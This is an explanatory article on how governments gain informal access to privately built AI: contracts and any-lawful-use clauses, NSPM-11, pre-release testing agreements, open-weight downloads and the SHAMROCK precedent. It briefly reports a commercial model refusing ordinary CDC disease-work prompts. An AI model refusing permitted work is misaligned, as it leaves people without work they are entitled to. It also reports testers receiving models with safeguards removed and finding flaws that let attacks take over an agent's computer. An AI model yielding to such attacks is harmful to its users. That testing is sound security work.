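# Informal State Access to Privately Built AI and What It Means for Safety

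## What counts as informal state access to private AI?

Private companies build almost all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and governments have become important customers for them. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Vinh Nguyen was the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, he says the United States now relies on a technology that it did not design, cannot replicate and would find hard to give up.

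States can gain access to private AI through a contract, a court order for a company's records, early testing that a company permits, or a minister's pressure on a chief executive. Access is informal when it rests on contract, voluntary agreement, unpublished terms or pressure, rather than on a public law that defines the access and provides independent review. Informal access may be lawful and sensible, and officials can arrange it in days where a statute might take years. However, its limits depend on what the officials and the company agree to, or on which of them has more leverage.

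### Six things a state can obtain

The simplest form of informal access is a government agency using the same model as any paying customer. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude when the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for disease work.

A government variant is a version of an AI model made for state users, and it usually refuses fewer requests than the public version. Anthropic's government variant is Claude Gov, which the US Department of War (called the Department of Defense until September 2025) has used since March 2025.

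Pre-release access is a government's use or testing of a model before the public or other customers have it. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests commercial AI, announced agreements for such access with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre may also test versions that customers will never get, because developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards (the technical measures that limit misuse). This lets it assess the models' underlying capabilities.

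The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model without its maker. An account on a company's servers gives much less control, because the company can close it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found an arrangement between these two at the Department of War. Anthropic supplies a model to the department or to a main contractor, and from then on cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The delivered model stays as it is until a newly trained one replaces it. These facts do not establish who among the department, its contractors and their cloud providers could copy or modify the weights.

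Users' data covers what people type into a model, the files they upload and the answers they receive. A state with access to this data learns about the people who use the model, and may have no interest in the model itself.

Findings made by a company's AI are a sixth object, one that has become important only recently. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and they are withholding their methods. As recently as July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had publicly described how the company's model found attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a cut-down version of a common cipher, neither of which threatened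 systems in use. The December statement cites no law that required the companies to tell the government first. They had good reasons to do so, since defenders need time to change their systems, but an agency that knows of an unpublished weakness can also use it to attack, without having run the model that found it.

### A company's own protections

Companies limit misuse of their models in five main ways, and a state may obtain a model with some of these protections missing.

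The developer first trains the model to follow human intentions and decline harmful requests. Safeguards include those trained refusals and separate software that detects or blocks harmful requests while the model is running. The usage policy is a contract in which the customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes. Monitoring means watching how people use the model so that the company can notice abuse that nothing blocked. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score that Anthropic cannot see.

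Unlike the rest, the safety framework binds the company, not the user. In it, the company publishes its commitments on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on such frameworks.

### Four tests of informality

How informal a kind of access is depends on whether a public law defines it, whether its terms are published, whether anyone independent of both the agency and the company approves it, and whether the company can refuse without penalty.

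The tests of law and independent approval are the core of the definition, and publication determines whether outsiders can check what is going on. Refusal is harder to use as a test, because companies often may not refuse the most formal kinds of access. A company that receives a court order has to comply, but it can first argue its case before a judge. Where there is neither a law nor a judge, the main remaining check is the company's freedom to refuse, and a penalty for refusing removes it. Losing other customers because the state has told them to stay away counts as a penalty, but losing a sale to the state does not, since any customer may shop elsewhere.

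| | A warrant for one user's chats | A classified contract | A "voluntary" testing agreement backed by the threat of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public law | Yes | For the purchase, hardly for the use | No statute |
| Published terms | The rules are public, though a judge may seal the warrant | Mostly not | No |
| Independent approval | A judge | None outside the executive | None |
| Refusal without penalty | No, but the company can go to court | In principle | On paper |

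The warrant is at the formal end of the scale. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, a warrant requires "probable cause" and must describe what the police may search. Someone other than the police therefore sets a limit on the state's power. The access can still be intrusive, because a person's conversations with a chatbot can be as revealing as a diary, and the company may have to hand them over against its will.

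The law covers less once a contract is classified. The United States regulates government purchasing in detail, and the Department of War's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, but such clearance concerns whether a supplier can be trusted with secrets. The limits on what the department could do with Claude were in Anthropic's usage policy, which by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Much of what the public knows about the negotiations over those limits comes from emails that surfaced in a lawsuit.

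Anthropic was free to refuse new terms, in which case the department could find another supplier. But when Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits, the department went further and designated the company a supply-chain risk, on the view that no vendor should have a veto over its operations. The court held the designation unlawful in August 2026. Nguyen and Horowitz report that, since June 2026, a presidential memorandum has also required national security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. Ending a contract is closer to an ordinary customer's choice than the designation was, though the difference may feel slight when the customer is this large.

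Testing agreements are the hardest case to classify, and the United States has a current example. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a framework under which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before its release. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the purpose as an "early look" at possible security risks, and the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but points to the institutions it builds, including secret benchmarks run by the NSA.

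The order is public, but the framework is not. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials went through a draft on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry do not know the thresholds that bring a model under review, or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models. The NSA's director decides which models are covered. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

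The order's text gives a company the right to decline a test. But on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of its Mythos and Fable models, including access by foreign nationals. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic switched both models off, and the government had not made the letter public when the company announced this, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The models returned after Anthropic had worked with the government on their security. These events don't prove that the letter was a punishment for refusing a test, but they show how fast the government can take a model off the market, and every company at the August meeting had seen it happen.

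### Project SHAMROCK

One US precedent is Operation SHAMROCK, in which telegraph companies gave US intelligence agencies copies of international telegrams from August 1945 to May 1975. The Senate's Church Committee investigated the operation in 1975 and 1976. Its report *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes SHAMROCK as probably the largest government interception programme that had ever affected Americans.

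It began as a continuation of legal wartime access. Censorship law had given the military all international telegraph traffic, and as the war ended the Army wanted to keep seeing foreign governments' messages. On 18 August 1945, two Army representatives travelled to New York. An official at ITT refused them, but a vice president of Western Union agreed to take part unless the Attorney General ruled it illegal. The representatives then returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one holding out. The presidents of ITT and RCA then agreed, on condition that the Attorney General approved. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The committee could not establish that the Attorney General ever gave his approval, but all three companies had joined by early October.

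In December 1947 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The following June, his office tried to get Congress to legalise the arrangement. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment in closed session, though not unanimously, and the administration dropped the matter because it did not want a debate on the Senate floor. The companies sought assurances again in 1949. The Church Committee found no sign that they did so after that.

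Meanwhile, the kind of access changed. At first clerks and analysts sorted paper tapes and microfilm by hand, and the volume probably kept them from selecting messages by content. RCA's telegraph company moved to magnetic tape in the early 1960s, and by 1964 the NSA could search its traffic by computer. The search terms came to include "watch lists" of American citizens, some of them active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. The NSA estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the programme's last two or three years. RCA and ITT were supplying almost all their international traffic, while Western Union's international company supplied only certain foreign messages and stopped in 1972. The NSA did not tell the companies that it was reading Americans' telegrams, the companies did not ask, and none of them could find a written agreement.

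The Church Committee found that the NSA had never obtained a warrant for a telegram, and concluded that the practice appeared to violate the Fourth Amendment. No court had ruled on the question, and the NSA's general counsel maintained that the amendment did not restrict interception carried out solely for foreign intelligence. SHAMROCK does badly on three of the four tests, which are law, publication and approval. Its result on the fourth, refusal, is more unusual. Nobody is known to have threatened the companies with anything worse than being the only one not to cooperate, and they denied getting any favours in return. They handed over telegrams for thirty years in response to appeals to patriotism and a few private promises.

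Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. The NSA said the programme had stopped producing valuable intelligence and the risk of exposure had grown. When the Church Committee (1975) disclosed it that November, Senators John Tower and Barry Goldwater objected that disclosure would damage national security, although Tower also called the programme "wrong and without the law". Church replied that an agency could restart a programme it had merely chosen to stop, and that the NSA needed a statute. He also told the hearing that nobody had introduced a bill to legalise SHAMROCK. The papers on the 1948 amendment turned up in the National Archives only the following April, while the committee's final report was at the printer.

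In 1978, after years of argument over whether a president could approve such surveillance without a warrant, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which established judicial review of electronic surveillance. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center traces the act to the committee's recommendations. According to Maranzani at History.com, the House passed it by 246 votes to 128 and the Senate by 95 to 1, and President Jimmy Carter signed it on 25 October. The act dealt with the collection of communications, so of the six things a state can now obtain from an AI company, users' data is closest to what Congress had in mind.

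## How do governments buy or download AI models?

States today usually get AI models through signed contracts, whereas the telegraph companies in SHAMROCK could find no written agreement for what they had done. States can also download some models without asking anyone. How an agency gets a model determines which of the maker's rules come with it.

### From the company to the soldier

A US defence agency can sign a contract with the developer, rent the model from a cloud provider that hosts it, or buy it from an integrator, a company that builds other companies' models into its own software. One purchase can involve all three. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic, the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir's software, running on Amazon's cloud.

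A contract binds only those who sign it. If the Department of War buys directly from the developer and the contract includes the developer's usage policy, the department has promised to follow that policy. If it buys from an integrator, the integrator has made that promise and has to put the same limits into its own contract with the department. If it doesn't, the developer may have a claim against the integrator but probably has none against the department.

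A company that sells the government a tool built on another company's model can also end up making promises it cannot keep. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on another company's model, which the seller uses under a standard online agreement it cannot negotiate. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the purchasing agency for much of the civilian government, proposed a clause that would have required the seller to certify that the model's developer met all of the government's terms.

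After a department buys a model, it seeks security approval, called an authorisation to operate, in which an official formally accepts the risk of running the system on a government network. The official looks mainly at whether the system protects the data on that network, so the approval does little to limit the missions the model may be used for. The department then installs the model or connects to it. In a classified deployment, the model runs on a network for secret information, where its maker may see little or nothing of how it is used. Work on such networks includes mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

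The last step is use by individual personnel. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes GenAI.mil, a platform the department launched in December 2025 to offer commercial AI models to its 3 million military and civilian personnel. A soldier who logs in has no contract with the developer and is bound by military law, orders and the department's own rules. The developer may not find out if the soldier does something the usage policy forbids, and if it does, it can only raise the matter with whoever signed the contract.

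### The any-lawful-use clause

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to use AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract through which the department buys AI services. This language lets the government use a model for anything the law does not forbid. The order also covers contracts with integrators, which can safely promise any lawful use only if the developer has given them the same freedom.

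Hegseth also told the department's AI office to get new models to military users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. He listed testing and certification among the things that slow the department down, and considered moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where a model doesn't fully follow human intentions. Many of the military's special rules for AI are department policy, so the board can waive them and make more uses permissible under the any-lawful-use clause without any change in the law.

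The government has a serious argument for the clause. The armed forces already work under the law of war, the Constitution and acts of Congress, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to negotiate with a software supplier. Defense One (2026) interprets the clause as holding AI to the same legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a higher one. But *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, calls the "all lawful use" demand highly unusual and points out that Anthropic was willing either to continue under its existing contract or to help the department wind it down.

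### What "lawful" leaves open

An any-lawful-use clause is only as strict as the law, and there is little law on some uses of AI. For example, US agencies have bought records from commercial data brokers, such as the locations of people's phones, that they might have needed a warrant to demand from a phone company. A model that can combine millions of such records makes them far more revealing. The contract wording that OpenAI published on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) required compliance with the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws but did not mention bought data. On 2 March, within days of signing, OpenAI announced additional wording that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal information. The two sides added this wording although, according to OpenAI, the department had always considered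 mass domestic surveillance illegal.

The US Department of Defense writes the main US rules for its own autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Certain autonomous weapons must pass one review before formal development and another before the military fields them. Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary may waive either or both "in cases of urgent military need". Outsiders have few ways to check how this works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies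 the directive to particular weapons.

The directive may also miss the military uses that best suit a language model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive's definitions centre on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. If a model draws up a list of targets for an officer to approve, the officer is still formally in charge, however little time they have to check it. In mid-2026 the House Armed Services Committee proposed extending the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". The bill that the Senate panel approved would define human judgement.

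Even when a law applies, the executive interprets it first. No court had tested the NSA's own reading of the Fourth Amendment when SHAMROCK came to light. In a classified deployment, government lawyers similarly decide what is lawful, the people affected rarely learn enough to sue, and the company may not know that a legally doubtful use has occurred. A contract could fill some of these gaps by naming forbidden uses, as Anthropic's usage policy did.

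### What other companies accepted

Fortune (2026) reported that by early May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to let the department use their AI in classified systems for any lawful purpose or on similar terms. Only Anthropic had refused. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on its national security AI policy, the department announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies that month.

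OpenAI has published the most about its terms. It names three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Google has said publicly only that it is "proud" to be among the companies that support national security, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The details of its contract are classified, so outsiders rely on The Information, a technology news site with sources close to the deal. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) repeat its account.

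| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "all lawful purposes" | "any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals | Not intended for domestic mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law or policy requires human control | Not without "appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Safety settings | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
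| Power to object | May end the contract after a breach | No veto over how the government uses the model |
| Source | Excerpts that OpenAI published | Anonymous sources |

The reports say much less about xAI's terms, beyond the broad permission itself. The same is true of Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's contract is weaker than the company's stated red lines. OpenAI says its technology will not direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit therefore depends partly on a policy the department can rewrite. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. It dates the 2023 weapons directive in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control mentions "Department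 policy" with no date. OpenAI has released only what it calls the relevant language, and the rest of the contract may settle the point.

The surveillance limits have a similar weakness. The added wording forbids intentional and deliberate surveillance of Americans, but it is open to dispute whether that covers Americans' data that an agency collects while pursuing a foreign target. OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. This restriction is substantial, but it does not appear in the clauses OpenAI published.

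Besides relying on the contract, OpenAI runs the model on cloud servers with its own safety software, including classifiers that detect forbidden requests, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board the weapon, which its cloud-only agreement rules out. This restriction makes it harder to put the model inside a drone, but does less to prevent a model in the cloud from proposing targets for people to approve. If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, the company has some means of noticing a breach. OpenAI claims the arrangement gives its contract more guardrails than Anthropic's had.

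Google appears to have given up more control. The reported wording on surveillance and weapons describes what the model should not be used for, but the company reportedly has no veto. Google can still decline to build a product, which is easier than controlling one after the sale. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

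No independent body enforces the limits in either case. OpenAI can end its contract, and the department can discipline its own personnel, but someone the military surveils in breach of the contract is not a party to it and probably couldn't sue under it. Congress could write such limits into law, though Axios reported in April that it was far from doing so.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

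On 5 June 2026, President Trump applied much of Hegseth's approach to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and every other agency with a national security role, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum does not use the phrase "any lawful use". Its central demand is that agencies ensure no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system their people depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval.

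The sentence is ambiguous. "Without Federal Government knowledge and approval" directly follows "materially modify", so it may apply only to modification. Agencies would then have to rule out any company's ability to disable a system, even with approval. The White House's fact sheet supports a softer reading, that a company may disable, degrade or modify a system with prior approval. Nguyen and Horowitz also read the rule this way and sum it up as "no kill switches".

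The rule covers what a company is able to do, even if it never does it. The version of Claude that the department received probably complies, since the court found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivery. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with the rule, because a company that runs the model on cloud servers and updates the classifiers at its own discretion can block a use that it allowed the day before. And if OpenAI ended its contract over a breach, which is the remedy it names, the department would lose the model. The department could solve this by approving certain updates in advance or by securing a handover period. Otherwise, the rule discourages agencies from using deployments in which a company can see and stop misuse.

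Agencies have good reason to want such a rule, because a military that plans an operation around an AI system could lose lives if the supplier switched it off halfway through, whether because of a policy disagreement, a business failure or an intruder in its network. Trump also ordered agencies to review their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt models from several vendors. When Google signed its deal, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, likewise called avoiding dependence on one vendor a priority. Having more suppliers makes the government less vulnerable to any one of them, but it also leaves each supplier with less power to insist on limits.

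The memorandum requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. They may do so for default, meaning the supplier failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The requirement also covers contracts under which the company is only a subcontractor, so a developer cannot avoid it by selling through an integrator. Conduct unrelated to kill switches can also lead to termination, because the policies forbid ideological bias in AI and require systems to be reliable and controllable. Trump did not define how many incidents make a pattern.

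Agencies can grant waivers for up to a year when they need a company for national security, for instance to test its models or share intelligence about threats. The head of the agency must personally report each waiver to two presidential assistants within 30 days. The memorandum requires no report to Congress or the public. An agency could therefore keep using a model that it considers indispensable while the government shuns its maker elsewhere, and the public might never know.

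The limits on the government itself are less specific. Agencies may not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", to censor free speech or to embed ideological bias, and commanders remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. The surveillance ban adds little to existing law, and under its final section the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, dismisses these assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, however, treats the surveillance ban as a sign of caution, because the administration's earlier directives had no such restrictions.

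Trump's memorandum also cancelled President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and its accompanying guidance. Biden's memorandum put more weight on safety. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists safe development, governance frameworks and international cooperation among the memorandum's aims. A companion framework prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons. It also required agencies to assess the risks before any use it classed as high-impact. The White House argues that the Biden memorandum slowed adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors.

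Much of the replacement for these rules had not yet been written in June. Trump set a deadline of 3 September, 90 days after signing, for a revised weapons directive, a policy on AI in national security systems, a plan for computing resources and a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". Agencies had until 3 October, 120 days after signing, to establish new purchasing procedures, security partnerships with companies, a joint strategy for managing AI risks and standard methods for testing models. No public report confirms that they completed any of these. They may have finished some without announcing it, since the annex is classified and the test methods are to be published only "where appropriate".

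The weapons directive has drawn the most attention. On 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would manage the risks of a revision that shortened testing or weakened human judgement over the use of force. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) noted that the revision was still pending on 24 July. If the revised directive required less of human operators, it might also loosen the limit on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract.

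### Civilian purchasing

The civilian government considered a clause like Hegseth's but then backed away from it. The March 2026 draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", overriding conflicting commercial terms, including a vendor's safety policies. It would also have gone further than the military clause by barring the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. An any-lawful-use clause alone permits the customer to use the system for any lawful purpose, but the model may still refuse a request.

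GSA dropped both provisions in June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The new draft limits the government's use of AI to the purposes in the contract and to commercially available features. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the government would have to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause. The draft also replaces a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for language models from US companies.

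The June text was still a proposal, open for public comment, but it shows that the US government can buy AI without demanding the right to every lawful use of it. This does not prove that the military could manage with the same terms, because civilian agencies have less need for secrecy and are less likely to face a supplier's objection during an emergency. But civilian agencies and the military both depend on their software, and GSA evidently judged that a narrower licence would be enough.

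### Models that a state can download

A government needs none of these contracts to get an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone can download. It can then train the model further on secret data and remove its refusals. The developer's only control over how the government uses the model is a licence that forbids certain uses.

Trump's memorandum tells agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source AI technologies". Running a model entirely on the government's own machines appeals to a national security agency because no vendor can switch it off, but the agency then has to test, secure and update the model itself.

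Meta's Llama models were an early test of whether a licence can prevent military use. Meta began releasing them in 2023 under terms that prohibited such use. In a 2024 paper, Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool they had built on an early Llama model to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Some of the researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the main research institute of the People's Liberation Army. Meta said that the army's use of its models was unauthorised. The paper does not show that the Chinese military used the tool in operations, and the Llama model it was built on was already well behind the best systems of the time.

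In November 2024, shortly after news of the paper spread, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. The Chinese researchers had used Llama without Meta's permission. Meta had no technical way to take back the weights once either group had downloaded them.

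## What do governments get before a model is released?

Contracts and downloads usually give governments models that other customers can get. Governments can also get access earlier, while the developer is still testing a model and deciding how to release it. This early access comes mostly through voluntary agreements whose full terms are not public.

### Testing agreements

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models, and the United States soon opened a body of the same name inside the Commerce Department. In 2025, the British body became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither is a regulator, so neither can stop a company from releasing a model.

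The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks.

Testers can do much of their work through an account on the company's servers, without holding the model's weights. But testers who don't know how a safeguard works may miss its weak points. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described giving the two institutes more access than an ordinary account provides. Anthropic provided models with and without safeguards, several versions of its classifiers, and internal documents on how they worked. OpenAI gave the British testers unpublished details of its safeguards and switched some of them off so that the testers could attack the rest separately. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in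 ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. About half of the attacks that combined these flaws with other tricks took over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

No public document sets a standard length for these tests. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and cautioned both times that their testing period was limited and their findings were preliminary. OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of the American institute's 40 cybersecurity exercises, while the best comparison model solved 35%. It was the only model to solve three of the exercises, all of which were practice puzzles in cryptography rather than attacks on the encryption that people use.

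The least documented point is whether testers may use a model for anything besides testing. To find out whether a model can write a working cyberattack, a tester has to ask it for one, and the result would also be useful to an attacker. An agreement could require testers to delete such results or keep them from intelligence agencies, but no published terms show whether any agreement does. In November 2024 the American institute formed a task force on national security testing, whose members included the NSA and the Department of Defense.

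There are good reasons to involve such agencies. In its proposal for a federal framework, OpenAI argues that the US government has capabilities no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. A company cannot easily check whether its model reveals nuclear secrets that its own staff may not know. But the same agencies could also use a capable model in their own operations. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says that if governments with early access were using a model's harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know". There is no public evidence that either institute has misused a model.

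### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order gave the NSA a leading part in this work. Under the order, the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA) had 60 days to set up a testing process and a voluntary framework. According to the Hoover Institution, the order was less ambitious than an earlier draft, which Trump had withdrawn.

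The process starts with classified benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that measure how good a model is at cyber operations. Secrecy keeps developers from training their models on the tasks and adversaries from learning what the government can detect. The agencies also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Both the benchmarks and the threshold concern only "advanced cyber capabilities", so the order would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking.

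The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and must consult several officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement. Ropes & Gray calls putting an intelligence agency in the lead a "significant institutional choice." The order does not name CAISI, which had been doing this kind of testing for two years, and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role.

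A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These organisations get the model early so they can strengthen their defences before attackers have it. The order specifically mentions critical infrastructure.

Many reports say instead that the 30 days come before public release. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, attributes that version to the White House's summary of the order. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) follows the order's text. The difference can be large. Under the order's text, if a company planned to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government could have it from 1 September, three months before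 the public. The order does not specify whether the government's access ends when the partners' access begins.

The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. "Use" is the only word in the order that suggests a limit on what officials may do with the model, and Trump left its definition to the framework.

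The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Officials may know better than a company which hospitals, banks or power grids most need to prepare. But early access is valuable, and the order has no criteria for who should receive it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a hypothetical example in which an administration secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. The order's stated purpose would make that choice hard to justify, but outsiders might never learn of it.

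The order's bar on mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. The bar therefore did not prevent the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, which relied on export-control law. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

### A secret framework and a public accord

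The White House was pressing companies to take part before the framework existed. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by 24 June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review and the White House was urging Meta to do the same. Meta attended the White House meeting on 4 August, and the AI Now Institute lists it among the companies taking part.

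A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework "was complete by the deadline". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework may have been less finished than the announcement implied, since 高 writes that people at the next day's meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

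The public knows the framework's contents only from people briefed on that meeting. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source (its maker keeps the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. If this account is right, "national security risks" could include much more than the cyber capabilities named in the order.

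During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs and limits on employees' access. These measures protect the company from theft. The logs could also show whether officials had used a model for something other than testing, if someone outside the testing agency reads them. The leaked details don't include any outside review of the logs.

The framework exempts open-weight models, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, describe as cheaper. This is odd for a safety measure, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a bad test result but cannot recall downloaded weights. The administration may have judged that open models were less capable, or that reviews would slow American developers but not their Chinese competitors. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had opposed early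 restrictions on open models, arguing that these models increase competition and help defenders.

Secrecy could also weaken the programme itself. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported an industry worry that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Officials had told the companies at the meeting that there would be a public event to promote the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models, on which much of its testing depends.

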